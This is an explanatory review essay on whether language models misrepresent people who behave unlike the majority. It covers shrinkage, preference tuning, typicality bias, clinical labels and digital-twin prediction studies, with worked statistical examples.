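# Whether Language Models Misrepresent People Who Behave Unlike the Majority

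## What it means to misrepresent someone who differs from the majority

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about a person from a record of that person's life, such as a diary, an interview transcript or survey answers. In an invented example, Marta, a 52-year-old bookkeeper, keeps a diary. She gets on well with her two sisters, but every Christmas she declines their invitations and walks alone along the coast. She calls it the best day of her year. Most people where she lives spend Christmas with relatives. A care worker pastes the diary into a chatbot and asks what Marta is like. The answer may be accurate, or it may describe someone more ordinary than Marta or someone with a problem she doesn't have.

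A model's output depends partly on how developers trained it. They begin by training it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) explains that training sets numerical weights according to how often tokens go together in the text, and that a mathematical operation then turns those weights into probabilities for the next token. After the words "The last King of France before the 1st Republic was Louis", nearly all the probability might fall on "XVI". A model with only this training makes a poor chatbot, so developers train it further on examples of questions with suitable answers, and then on judgements about which of several answers is better, a step called preference tuning. The judges can be people or models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, for example, has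 Claude rank possible responses in the light of a written constitution. A judge comparing two descriptions of Marta can check them against her diary, but can rarely check them against Marta herself.

### Three ways to get Marta wrong

A description, summary or prediction misrepresents a person when it departs from the evidence about them, or from what they can show to be true of themselves. By this definition, a description can be fair even if the person dislikes it. If Marta's entries for each January record weeks of regret, for example, it is fair for a description of her to mention regret.

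Suppose the diary runs only from March to October, and the care worker asks how Marta will spend Christmas. The model answers that she will spend it with her sisters. Nothing in the diary contradicts this, and for most people with two friendly sisters it would be right. The model lacks information, so it guesses the average, which is often the safest guess statistically. Gaps in a record can also mislead in other ways. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers people's motives from records of their computer use. One participant found several inferences skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break.

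Now suppose the diary covers four full years and records four Christmas walks, but the model still predicts that Marta will join her sisters this time. The diary contained the relevant information and the model's prediction went against it, so a longer diary would not have helped.

The model may also report correctly that Marta takes the walks and enjoys them, but add that she withdraws from her family at holidays and may need help with social isolation. The facts are right, but the judgement assumes that contented people spend Christmas in company. In a mild version of this from the study by Zhao and colleagues, the system inferred that the time one man spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and treated that tension as harmful. He wondered, "do I have a problem?", before deciding that the tension was real but not harmful. This was an exception, as participants rated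 the system's inferences as fairly accurate, at 1.30 on average on a scale from −3 to 3. Such a judgement matters more when a clinician reads it. In *You must not fool yourself*, Ruttenberg (2026) warns that AI systems trained mostly on the behaviour of people without conditions such as autism will end up "encoding pathology where there is difference". Ruttenberg bases this argument on other people's studies and does not test any system.

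These failures need different tests and different fixes. Giving the model more information corrects a guess made in ignorance but doesn't help when the model overrides evidence it already has. A line-by-line fact check catches overridden evidence but misses the remark about social isolation. The failures can also distort the picture of Marta in opposite directions. Guessing the average and overriding the diary both make her look more typical than she is, an error known here as a pull towards the average, while the remark about isolation makes her look more troubled than she is.

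Errors caused by having too little information about a person can be mistaken for errors caused by a model's assumptions. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then had GPT-5 predict their answers to 25 dilemma questions. Missing information accounted for most of the 453 wrong multiple-choice predictions that an auditor reviewed. For 85 percent of them, the auditor found no evidence in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. Only 31 of the errors counted as failures of reasoning.

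The phrase "normative interpretive biases" comes from the same paper. In its first version, which covered 20 of the participants, Su and colleagues warned that such biases might "systematically misrepresent individuals who deviate from majority-aligned behavioral patterns". Normative interpretive bias means reading a person against an assumed norm, so that difference is left out, explained away or described as a fault. It covers the overridden diary and the remark about isolation, but not the honest guess. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established measure. Su and colleagues chose it after reading cases where predictions had failed and noticing a preference for rule-following, harmony and compromise. They offered no scale for it and no count of errors in the opposite direction. Clinical psychologists have long used the similar term "interpretation bias" for a patient's tendency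 to interpret ambiguous situations negatively, and they do have tests for it. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret ambiguous mental states, cites one that Berna and colleagues published in 2011, an ambiguous scenarios test for depressed mood.

### Unusual people and minority groups

An atypical person is someone whose behaviour, answers or way of expressing themselves lies far from what is common in a stated population. The population must be stated because someone who goes to bed at eight in the evening is atypical among students but not among bakers. Garcia and colleagues also define typicality relative to a population. In their definition, a person interprets a text typically when most members of some population would take it to mean much the same thing. A patient prone to paranoia might hear a threat in "Do everyone a favour, please", where most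 people would hear a request. Garcia and colleagues are mainly concerned with how such a patient understands a chatbot, rather than how a chatbot describes the patient, but their definition can be used for both and contains no demographic category.

A demographic minority is a group that shares a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or disability. Someone may belong to the majority in every census category and still behave unusually, while a neighbour from a small ethnic minority may keep the same hours and hold the same opinions as everyone else in the street. A speaker at a machine-learning workshop run by the W3C, the web standards body, made a similar distinction. The speaker traced some discrimination to gaps in data and biased labelling, but called the disadvantage that statistical methods impose on "small minorities and outliers" much more fundamental. Disabled people belong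 in both groups because they are a recognised minority and also differ so much from one another that an average over all of them describes few of them well.

Most studies nevertheless measure groups, because a tester can change a demographic label and leave everything else in place. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Schnepper and colleagues, who changed the gender of patients and their partners in published case descriptions of eating disorders but kept the clinical information the same. If a model's assessments shift by more than they normally vary between runs, the label caused the shift.

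Researchers can't tell whether a model misrepresents unusual behaviour by changing the behaviour and comparing the outputs. If Marta's walk is changed to a family dinner, the correct description changes too, so a difference between the outputs doesn't show that the model misrepresented her. The researcher has to know the truth about Marta, which means asking her, and then asking many other people who are unusual in different ways. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) partly does this by comparing what disabled people write about themselves with what models write when they portray disabled people, but it still compares two portrayals of a group. A model could get the average of every group right and still miss the differences between individuals within each group, so group studies only indirectly show whether models misrepresent atypical people.

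### When errors are systematic

Any method of describing people makes mistakes, so one wrong prediction about one person is very little evidence of misrepresentation. Suppose a survey asks Marta how much she enjoys being alone, on a scale from 1 to 7, where the average answer is 4. She answers 7 and the model predicts 5. Part of that error may be chance, because she might have answered 6 on another day.

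Errors are systematic when they form a pattern across many people or questions that random error would not produce. They may grow with a person's distance from the norm or consistently go in one direction, and either can happen without the other. For example, a model may make some unusual people sound too bland and others too strange, so that its errors grow with distance from the norm but have no consistent direction. A model that overstates everyone's kindness by one point errs in a consistent direction, but by the same amount for ordinary and unusual people.

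Averaging a model's errors can hide the lean. A model that predicts 4, the average answer, for everyone is three points too low for Marta and three points too high for a man who answered 1. The two errors average to zero, so the model looks unbiased, even though it missed both people by their full deviation, the gap between a person's answer and the average answer. To detect the lean, a researcher has to compare each error with that person's deviation.

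Language models have made a directional error of this sort about whole societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with survey data on norms about behaviour such as swearing, flirting and laughing out loud. Four models, prompted in the local languages of 16 societies, made the societies look more alike than they are. They scored between 0.58 and 0.82 on a measure of how much of the real variation their estimates preserved, where 1 would mean no shortfall. The measure covers only variation between societies, so it does not capture people who swear more than others in their own society.

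### Qualitative coding and Cohen's kappa

People reveal much about themselves in words. To count what they reveal, researchers use qualitative coding, which means labelling passages of text by meaning. The coder, who may be a person or a program, takes the labels from a fixed list in deductive coding and develops them from the text in inductive coding. The choice of label can determine whether someone is misrepresented before any counting starts. For example, one coder tags Marta's Christmas entry "chosen solitude" and another tags it "isolation".

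To find out whether labels depend on who assigns them, researchers have two coders label the same passages and compare the results. Raw agreement flatters the coders when one label is rare. Suppose two people read 100 passages and mark each one that describes chosen solitude:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 5 | 5 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 passages out of 100. But each coder says "no" 90 percent of the time, so two coders who ignored the text and kept to those proportions would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the passages. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

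kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is only 0.44 here, despite 90 percent raw agreement, because both coders marked only 5 of the 15 passages that at least one of them marked. Passages about unusual behaviour will often carry the rare labels, so raw agreement is least informative about atypical people.

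The audit by Su and colleagues shows the same gap in practice. A second auditor sorted the errors into the same set of causes and agreed with the first on 90.5 percent of the labels, but kappa was only 0.58 because both attributed most errors to missing information. For separate labels that sorted the model's explanations by type, the paper reports 95 percent agreement among three human annotators but no kappa. About nine in ten explanations were of a single type, so chance alone would probably have produced agreement of 80 percent or more.

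A high kappa also doesn't mean the labels are correct. Two coders who both regard solitude as a problem will agree perfectly when they label Marta's entry "isolation". The two auditors in that study were language models from different companies, and if models share a norm, the second auditor is a weak check on the first.

### When a wrong description does harm

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm that an automated system can cause. Allocative harm is the loss of something material, such as a job, a loan or a treatment. Representational harm comes from the way a system depicts a person or a group. Earlier definitions mostly listed outward signs of representational harm, such as stereotyping, skewed portrayals and demeaning language. Chien and Danks extend the term to changes in what people think and feel that may later harm them.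 Their example is a loan applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still approves. The applicant gets the money but may come away with a false and lower opinion of themselves.

Harm and inaccuracy are separate questions, since an accurate description can hurt someone a good deal, while a wrong guess about Marta's Christmas in an anonymous dataset may hurt nobody. Chien and Danks also point out that serious harm to one individual may not show up in figures for a group. This matters for atypical people, who may not belong to any group in which the harms they suffer would be counted together.

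Care notes are an obvious place where misrepresentation could do harm. Ruttenberg reports that generative AI already produces clinical summaries and care plans at scale, and the next care worker will see a line about social isolation in Marta's file without having read the diary. Su and colleagues name clinical assessment and hiring as settings where a wrong inference about someone's behaviour would have real consequences. An applicant who solves problems in an odd but effective way could lose a job because a summary mentions only that the approach was odd. A social research study that obscures its unusual participants will report more consensus than it found. When a council uses a model to condense thousands of responses to a public consultation, the summary is most likely to lose objections that only a few residents could make, such as night-shift workers' objection to cutting a bus they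 need.

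## Why training on typical data might distort atypical people

One reason to expect distortion is statistical and applies to any careful guesser, human or machine. When evidence about people is unreliable, guesses that lean towards the average are more accurate across a population but less accurate for its most unusual members. The other reasons concern how developers train language models and what the training text contains.

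### The best guess about an unusual person

Suppose that sociability in Marta's town follows a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of residents fall between 60 and 80. A questionnaire measures sociability with a random error that also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Marta scores 40 on the questionnaire.

The best estimate of her true score is higher than 40. True scores that low are rare, so a large error probably accounts for part of the gap. The weight that the questionnaire deserves depends on how much people vary compared with how much the questionnaire errs:

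weight = variance of the trait / (variance of the trait + variance of the error) = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5

estimate = 70 + 0.5 × (40 − 70) = 55

Residents who get 40 on the questionnaire have an average true score of 55, and fewer than 2 in 100 of them have a true score of 40 or below. For someone who knows only Marta's result, the best guess of her true score is 55.

Moving every result halfway to the mean has two effects on a resident whose true score lies d points from 70. It halves the random error, which cuts that part of the squared error from 100 to 25. It also leaves the estimate d/2 points short on average, which adds d²/4. The average squared error is therefore 25 + d²/4. Across the whole town d² averages 100, so the figure comes to 50, half of what the raw questionnaire gives. The gain is very uneven:

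| True score | Squared error, raw result | Squared error, halfway estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 25 |
| 60 or 80 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 or 90 | 100 | 125 |
| 40 or 100 | 100 | 250 |

The two methods are equally accurate for residents whose true scores are about 17.3 points, or 1.73 standard deviations, from the mean. For the roughly 8 percent of residents who are further out, the raw result is more accurate. If Marta's true score is 40, repeated questionnaires would give raw results scattered around 40 and estimates scattered around 55.

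The halfway estimates also make the town look more uniform than it is. Of 10,000 residents, about 228 truly score below 50, but only about 23 of the estimates fall there. An official who used the estimates to count very solitary residents would get about a tenth of the true number, even though each estimate was the best available guess about one person.

Statisticians call this method shrinkage. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, review how economists use it to judge teachers and schools from test results. A teacher's extreme but imprecise result moves a long way towards the mean, while a precise one hardly moves. They acknowledge that shrinkage understates true outliers, but accept this because it makes the estimates more reliable as a group. They consider ordinary regression sufficient for someone who wants to know about one particular teacher. In *Shrinkage Estimators in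 Online Experiments* (2019), which used real data, shrinkage improved the estimates for about 90 percent of the options compared, and only extreme options tended to lose accuracy.

### How a model turns frequencies into one answer

A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but its initial training pushes it in a similar direction. It predicts text best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If a diary doesn't reveal how its writer spends Christmas, the model should assign most of the probability to a family dinner.

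A model with such probabilities can still describe unusual people. Suppose that 90 percent of similar diarists dine with their families at Christmas and 10 percent do something else. A model that answered in those proportions would describe about the right number of unusual Christmases, though often for the wrong people. If it always picked the most likely answer, it would describe none. How often it picks less likely answers depends partly on a setting called temperature. Garcia and colleagues explain that a higher temperature gives less likely tokens a larger share of the probability.

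A chatbot can give the correct proportions for a group and still fail to reproduce them when it predicts individuals. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) links this failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. Such a model might correctly state that one in ten people with a certain background spends Christmas alone, then predict a family dinner for all ten. If a researcher used it to simulate a town one resident at a time, the people who spend Christmas alone would be missing.

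### What raters reward

Preference tuning can turn a majority view into nearly the only view. Suppose that seven in ten raters prefer a description of Marta as lonely, three in ten prefer a description of her as content, and the untuned model is equally likely to produce either. A common method of converting these preferences into scores puts "lonely" ahead of "content" by log(7/3). Tuning then makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves from its earlier version. In the standard solution, the odds of "lonely" against "content" become (7/3)^(1/β).

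When β is 1, the model describes Marta as lonely 70 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who did. When β is 0.5, it does so 84 percent of the time. When β is 0.1, the odds that it calls her lonely are nearly 4,800 to 1, so the minority's judgement almost disappears. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the narrow range of perspectives in tuned models to this kind of penalty, which leads them to "overweight majority opinions". The paper proposes changing the penalty so that developers can control diversity separately.

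A further bias can arise even if all the raters agree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this preference enters the ratings. They call it typicality bias. They model a rater's score for an answer as

score = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer under the untuned model) + noise

If α is above zero, a more typical answer gets a higher score than an equally useful but less typical one. After tuning, the probabilities of equally useful answers are proportional to their old probabilities raised to the power γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose two equally useful descriptions of Marta start with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If γ is 2, their new probabilities are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.04, so the more typical description appears 94 percent of the time. If γ is 3, it appears more than 98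 percent of the time.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using a dataset in which raters had marked answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal marks for correctness and calculated how probable each answer was under two untuned models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In a separate test on four datasets, untuned models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. GPT-4 had supplied the judgements in one of the four datasets, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

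This is good evidence about familiar wording, but the raters were not judging descriptions of people, and a model can describe an unusual life in ordinary prose. The finding extends to familiar lives only if stock phrases, such as "may be at risk of social isolation", carry conventional interpretations. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. Going by the formula, the effect should be strongest when two answers seem equally good, because familiarity then acts as a tie-breaker. Two descriptions of Marta will often seem equally good to a rater who can't ask her. If the diary plainly contradicts one of them, its lower usefulness should count against it.

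Evidence on whether tuning generally narrows a model's output is mixed. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, preserved diversity, while a common form of preference tuning reduced it. After tuning, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test of truthfulness produced answers that all had the same meaning. This is not a fault when a question has one right answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can also be more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. Developers can therefore avoid excessive uniformity, at least when they have a sample of the variety they want.

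### A pull towards the ideal

Models may also mix up what people usually do with what they ought to do. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's answer combines a descriptive part, which reflects what is common, with a prescriptive part, which reflects an ideal. To separate the two, the researchers asked for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind.

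In *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), an early version of the work, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.5 hours, an ideal of 2 and a spontaneous answer of 2.5 when set to choose the most likely tokens. The spontaneous answer was two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. At a higher temperature, the answer fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories. This second result is weaker than it looks, because 32 of the 36 answers were between 2 and 6, including 3.7 for calories in a day and 3.2 for hours of sleep. The ideal was lower than the average in most categories, so a tendency to give small numbers would produce much of the same pattern.

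A second experiment avoids that problem by using an invented hobby, "glubbing". The researchers gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. In one version more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and a control version had no grades. The model gave figures close to the true average in every version, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers shifted towards the hours with better grades.

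The researchers later extended the work to 500 real concepts and 15 models. Their summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that answers leaned towards the ideal across models and subjects, and that this tendency grew with model size and instruction tuning. In a medical case, GPT-4, acting as a doctor, recommended shorter-than-average recovery times significantly more often than chance would predict. Such advice would be bad for a patient who heals unusually slowly. The models' ideals often differed from people's, and the researchers had not established where the models' ideals came from.

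In these experiments, the researchers asked models for a number about people in general. They didn't give a model a detailed record of one person and check whether its description drifted from that record. If the effect carries over to descriptions of individuals, it could lead a model to override evidence about someone whose habits fall short of an ideal, and encourage judgements like the remark that Marta may need help. The researchers found that models' idea of a typical example also leans towards the ideal, much as people's idea of what is normal does. A model with this idea of normality could treat a rare habit as a worse one.

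### Labels that already treat difference as a deficit

A model can also learn a judgement of this kind directly from professional records. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* (Niederlohmann, 2026) describes an invented intake interview with an autistic adult. The patient gives brief answers, looks at the floor, asks for the questions in writing and declines to have a second clinician in the room. One clinician might write "guarded" or "poor alliance" (a weak working relationship with the therapist). Another might record what the patient did and asked for, offer a written agenda, and wait to see what changed.

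The short labels leave out the circumstances, so a reader who sees only "flat affect" can't tell that the room was noisy or that the patient communicates better in writing. Niederlohmann argues that such labels turn an interpretation of one meeting into a lasting fact about the person, and that AI systems can then pick it up when developers train a model on records that contain the labels or when a note-writing tool copies old phrases into new notes. A triage tool might also count short or delayed replies as a sign of risk when the person is overloaded or just writes that way.

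This mechanism explains why a model might describe difference as a fault even when all its facts are right, and it does not involve averaging. If clinicians usually label solitude as withdrawal, a model that reproduces their labels perfectly will judge Marta the same way. Testing the model against more clinical records would only confirm that it agrees with clinicians.

Niederlohmann presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. The examples of AI tools are illustrations, and there is no validated measure yet for the underlying idea that services mistake visible warmth and closeness for engagement. Niederlohmann also warns that distance and brief answers can be signs of severe depression or psychosis, so a system that always treated them as harmless differences would misrepresent some patients too.

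Ruttenberg makes the stronger claim that systems trained mostly on typical behaviour will "actively misrepresent" neurodivergent users, such as people with autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), as well as serve them poorly. Ruttenberg cites three kinds of evidence. Studies found that language models have negative associations with terms for neurodivergence, even for autistic traits such as honesty and directness. A review of 52 studies of language-processing systems for mental health found that none had dealt with every potential source of bias. Research on conversational agents in use has described harms including emotional dependency and reinforcing stigma that users already feel.

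Ruttenberg also says that bias in a language model doesn't confirm equivalent harm in a deployed clinical tool, and that neither shows how much harm occurs in real services. Most of the evidence concerns autistic adults and adults with ADHD. Elsewhere Ruttenberg writes of a "substantial risk" of misrepresentation, which fits the evidence better than the prediction that systems will misrepresent people. A negative association with the word "autistic" could affect how a model describes an autistic patient, but someone would have to compare such descriptions with the patients themselves to find out.

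### Replies written for typical readers

Garcia and colleagues reach a related conclusion about what chatbots write to people rather than about them. They call an output model-typical if it is representative of what the model is likely to produce. A model-typical reply suits most users because they use and interpret language in the usual way. It may not suit someone who interprets language unusually, which Garcia and colleagues call the problem of atypicality.

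The main example is an imaginary patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia, who writes that the cartel is after him and asks what to do. Such a message would usually be read as coming from someone in danger, so a typical model reply takes the claim at face value and suggests contacting the police or going into hiding. This would be sensible advice for most people who sent that message, but it may strengthen the patient's delusion. The patient may also find the reply entirely appropriate, so a developer who relied on user satisfaction would not notice the problem.

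Garcia and colleagues argue that a model may fail to recognise the claim as false, because models sometimes produce falsehoods themselves and usually lack the facts to check a claim like this one. Even a model that recognised the falsehood would still have to decide what to write. A psychiatrist might acknowledge the patient's fear without endorsing the belief, gently challenge the belief, or change the subject, depending on trust, the patient's state at that moment and the wider treatment plan. Clinicians generally regard playing along with the delusion as harmful.

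Better prompts are an unreliable remedy because a person in acute distress is unlikely to write careful instructions. Fine-tuning on examples from psychiatric care could do more. Garcia and colleagues expect it to help "typically atypical" patients, whose condition follows a well-studied pattern. They doubt it would help the "atypically atypical", whose symptoms or circumstances are rare even among patients. They note that major depression alone can involve up to 227 combinations of symptoms.

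Garcia and colleagues describe a patient whose paranoia flares up when routines break down. Snow has closed the only nearby shop, medication may run out, and the partner who usually calms the patient is stranded at work. A chatbot given the diagnosis but not the situation might suggest calling the partner, which would draw attention to the patient's isolation. The chatbot could ask questions, but someone in crisis may be unable to answer them. Constant monitoring could supply the facts, but it would reduce the patient's privacy and could make the paranoia worse. They conclude that developers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and they propose certifying chatbots in stages for particular groups and settings.

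Garcia and colleagues make a philosophical argument and don't test how any chatbot answers the cartel message. They also deliberately set aside differences between models. Developers can train a model to respond carefully to signs of psychosis, which makes the careful reply the model-typical one. This doesn't affect the argument about rare circumstances, but that argument also applies to human therapists, who can't know everything about a new patient either. Garcia and colleagues accept that a chatbot may still be useful to the person in the snowstorm, who could not have seen a therapist anyway.

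The argument bears on misrepresentation only indirectly, because a reply can be unsuitable without describing anyone. The link is the assumption that a user means what most people would mean. In the cartel case, this assumption makes the patient look more ordinary than he is. Ruttenberg and Niederlohmann fear the opposite error, that systems will mistake difference for illness. Correcting one error could worsen the other. For example, a model trained to treat improbable stories as possible delusions would respond better to the patient but worse to a journalist whom a cartel really had threatened.

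### Context, training data and rational guessing

Evidence about a person can outweigh what is common. In the sociability example, the halfway estimate was right only because the questionnaire was so unreliable. If Marta's result is still 40 but the standard deviation of the error is smaller, the best estimate stays closer to her result:

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the evidence | Best estimate for a result of 40 |
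|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 41 |

An estimate based on a long and consistent diary should therefore depend little on the average. Whether an estimate is reasonable or overrides the evidence depends on the size of the error. With an error of 10, 55 is the best possible estimate for Marta, but with an error of 5 it is nine points too close to the mean. The theory does not imply that models must make this mistake, so only measurements on real people can show whether they do. The glubbing experiment is encouraging because GPT-4 correctly reported an average that it could only have learned from the prompt. However, the grades in the prompt slanted its spontaneous answers, so added context can also introduce a norm.

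Adding context about a person gives a reader more evidence, but it helps less with interpreting that evidence. Suppose Marta goes for a walk alone at Christmas and writes in her diary that it was the best day of her year. A reader who assumes that nobody is happy alone at Christmas can conclude that she is pretending to be happy, and can interpret the same line in next year's diary the same way.

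Another defence of language models is that their training text includes unusual people and minority opinions, and there is evidence that tuned models retain much of this variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer directly, and recovered about two-thirds of the untuned model's diversity. Part of the loss is therefore in the model's default answers, not in what it has learned.

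Varied training text can teach a model that some people enjoy a solitary Christmas, but only Marta's own record can confirm that she does. Who wrote the text also matters. If most of what a model learns about people with some unusual trait comes from their clinicians, it may learn a great deal about them and still absorb the labels that Niederlohmann criticises.

Leaning towards the average is rational when evidence is weak. The worked example proves this, given its assumptions, when the aim is to minimise the average squared error over everyone. Someone who cares more about avoiding very large errors would choose a different rule. The statisticians Efron and Morris noted that the usual estimate performs badly for values far from the mean. They proposed compromises between that estimate and the raw evidence, which avoid this problem and still do well for ordinary cases.

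The proof also assumes a bell curve, in which extreme people are very rare. If extremes are more common than that, an extreme result is more likely to be genuine, and the best estimate stays closer to it. The choice of population also matters, because the average for people who live alone may suit Marta better than the average for the whole town. And a single number doesn't show how uncertain the guess is. With the unreliable questionnaire, there is a 95 percent chance that Marta's true score lies between about 41 and 69. That range gives a care worker a reason to ask her, which they may not think to do if they see only "55".

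### Matching the mechanisms to the failures

The mechanisms predict errors in different directions, and some could produce more than one of the failures in Marta's case:

| Mechanism | Failure it could explain | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning on what is common when the record is thin | A guess made in ignorance | Towards the average, fading as the record grows |
| Pooled preference judgements | An overconfident guess, or overridden evidence if most raters discounted the unusual facts | Towards the description that most raters prefer |
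| Raters' liking for familiar text | A conventional guess, or overridden evidence if familiarity outweighs accuracy | Towards conventional descriptions |
| Mixing the common with the ideal | Overridden evidence, or difference described as a fault | Towards the ideal, which may lie on either side of the person |
| Inherited clinical labels | Difference described as a fault | Towards illness or deficit |
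| Assuming that a user means what most people mean | A guess made in ignorance | Towards an ordinary interpretation |

People whose unusual habits count as virtues can help to separate these explanations. One example is a man who drinks no alcohol in a town where most people drink moderately. If a model treats abstinence as the ideal, leaning on what is common would make it overstate his drinking, but a pull towards the ideal would not. Inherited labels might make it raise the possibility that he once had a drinking problem. A study of only heavy drinkers could not tell the first two mechanisms apart, because both would make the model understate how much they drink.

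## Predicting what particular people would answer

Researchers can test whether a model makes people look more average than they are by having it predict real people's answers. They give the model a persona, a description of one person that may be a few demographic facts, a set of survey answers or an interview transcript. The model then tries to answer new questions as that person would, and the researchers compare its answers with the person's own. A model used this way is often called a digital twin.

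### High accuracy from almost no information

Much of the evidence comes from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset. Toubia and colleagues built it by asking 2,058 people in the United States more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They held some answers back and had models predict them. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 72 percent. That is 88 percent of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers when asked again.

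Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. This megastudy measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. Its accuracy score depends on how close a prediction comes to the person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 counts as 0.83. Peng and colleagues varied how much GPT-4.1 knew about each participant:

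| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record made the predictions hardly more accurate than the demographic facts did, and a model given no information about the person did almost as well. The correlation is more informative about individuals because it measures, for each question, whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. The full record clearly improved the correlation, but 0.2 is weak.

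### Separating the person from the question

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can score well on accuracy while knowing little about anyone. They split each answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it:

answer = item mean + deviation

A model that predicts the item mean for everyone makes small errors when most people answer close to that mean. To test whether a model can also predict how individuals differ from the mean, Ahn and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtract the human item mean from both the answers and the predictions. They then correlate the actual and predicted deviations across all people and questions, and square the correlation to get a score they call de-meaned R².

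Suppose Marta, Jonas and Petra rate how much they enjoy being alone. Their average is 50, and two models predict their answers:

| | Answer | Deviation | Model A predicts | Predicted deviation | Model B predicts | Predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 90 | +40 | 55 | +5 | 50 | 0 |
| Jonas | 40 | −10 | 50 | 0 | 55 | +5 |
| Petra | 20 | −30 | 45 | −5 | 45 | −5 |

The deviations in each column add up to zero, which makes the calculation short. For Model B, the products of actual and predicted deviations are 0, −50 and 150, which sum to 100. The squared actual deviations sum to 2,600, and the squared predicted deviations sum to 50.

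de-meaned R² = 100² / (2,600 × 50) = 0.077, or 7.7 percent

Model B's predictions are off by 26.7 points on average, the same as predicting 50 for all three people. Both score 73.3 out of 100 for accuracy, so the accuracy score doesn't show how little information Model B's predictions contain about them.

Model A scores 94 percent on de-meaned R² because it puts the three people in the right order with roughly the right spacing, but its prediction for Marta is 35 points too low. Predictions can therefore be far from people's answers even when de-meaned R² is high. A low de-meaned R² does show that a model barely distinguishes one person from another.

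Ahn and colleagues use the term individual fidelity for how well predictions match each person's deviations from the average. A model can reproduce a group's average and spread perfectly and still lack individual fidelity, because shuffling its predictions among the participants would leave both unchanged while giving nearly everyone a prediction made for someone else. In a review of 52 empirical papers that used such simulations, Ahn and colleagues found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the average answer alone would have predicted those answers.

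### Results in four datasets

Ahn and colleagues made that comparison with predictions from models that other researchers had built. Besides the megastudy and Twin-2K-500, they used four questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES) and 40 experiments from a collection named SocSci210. The last two columns give accuracy out of 100:

| Dataset | Model | De-meaned R² | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer |
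|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |

In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's prediction for each person. Ahn and colleagues call such models item-mean surrogates, because most of their accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer a question.

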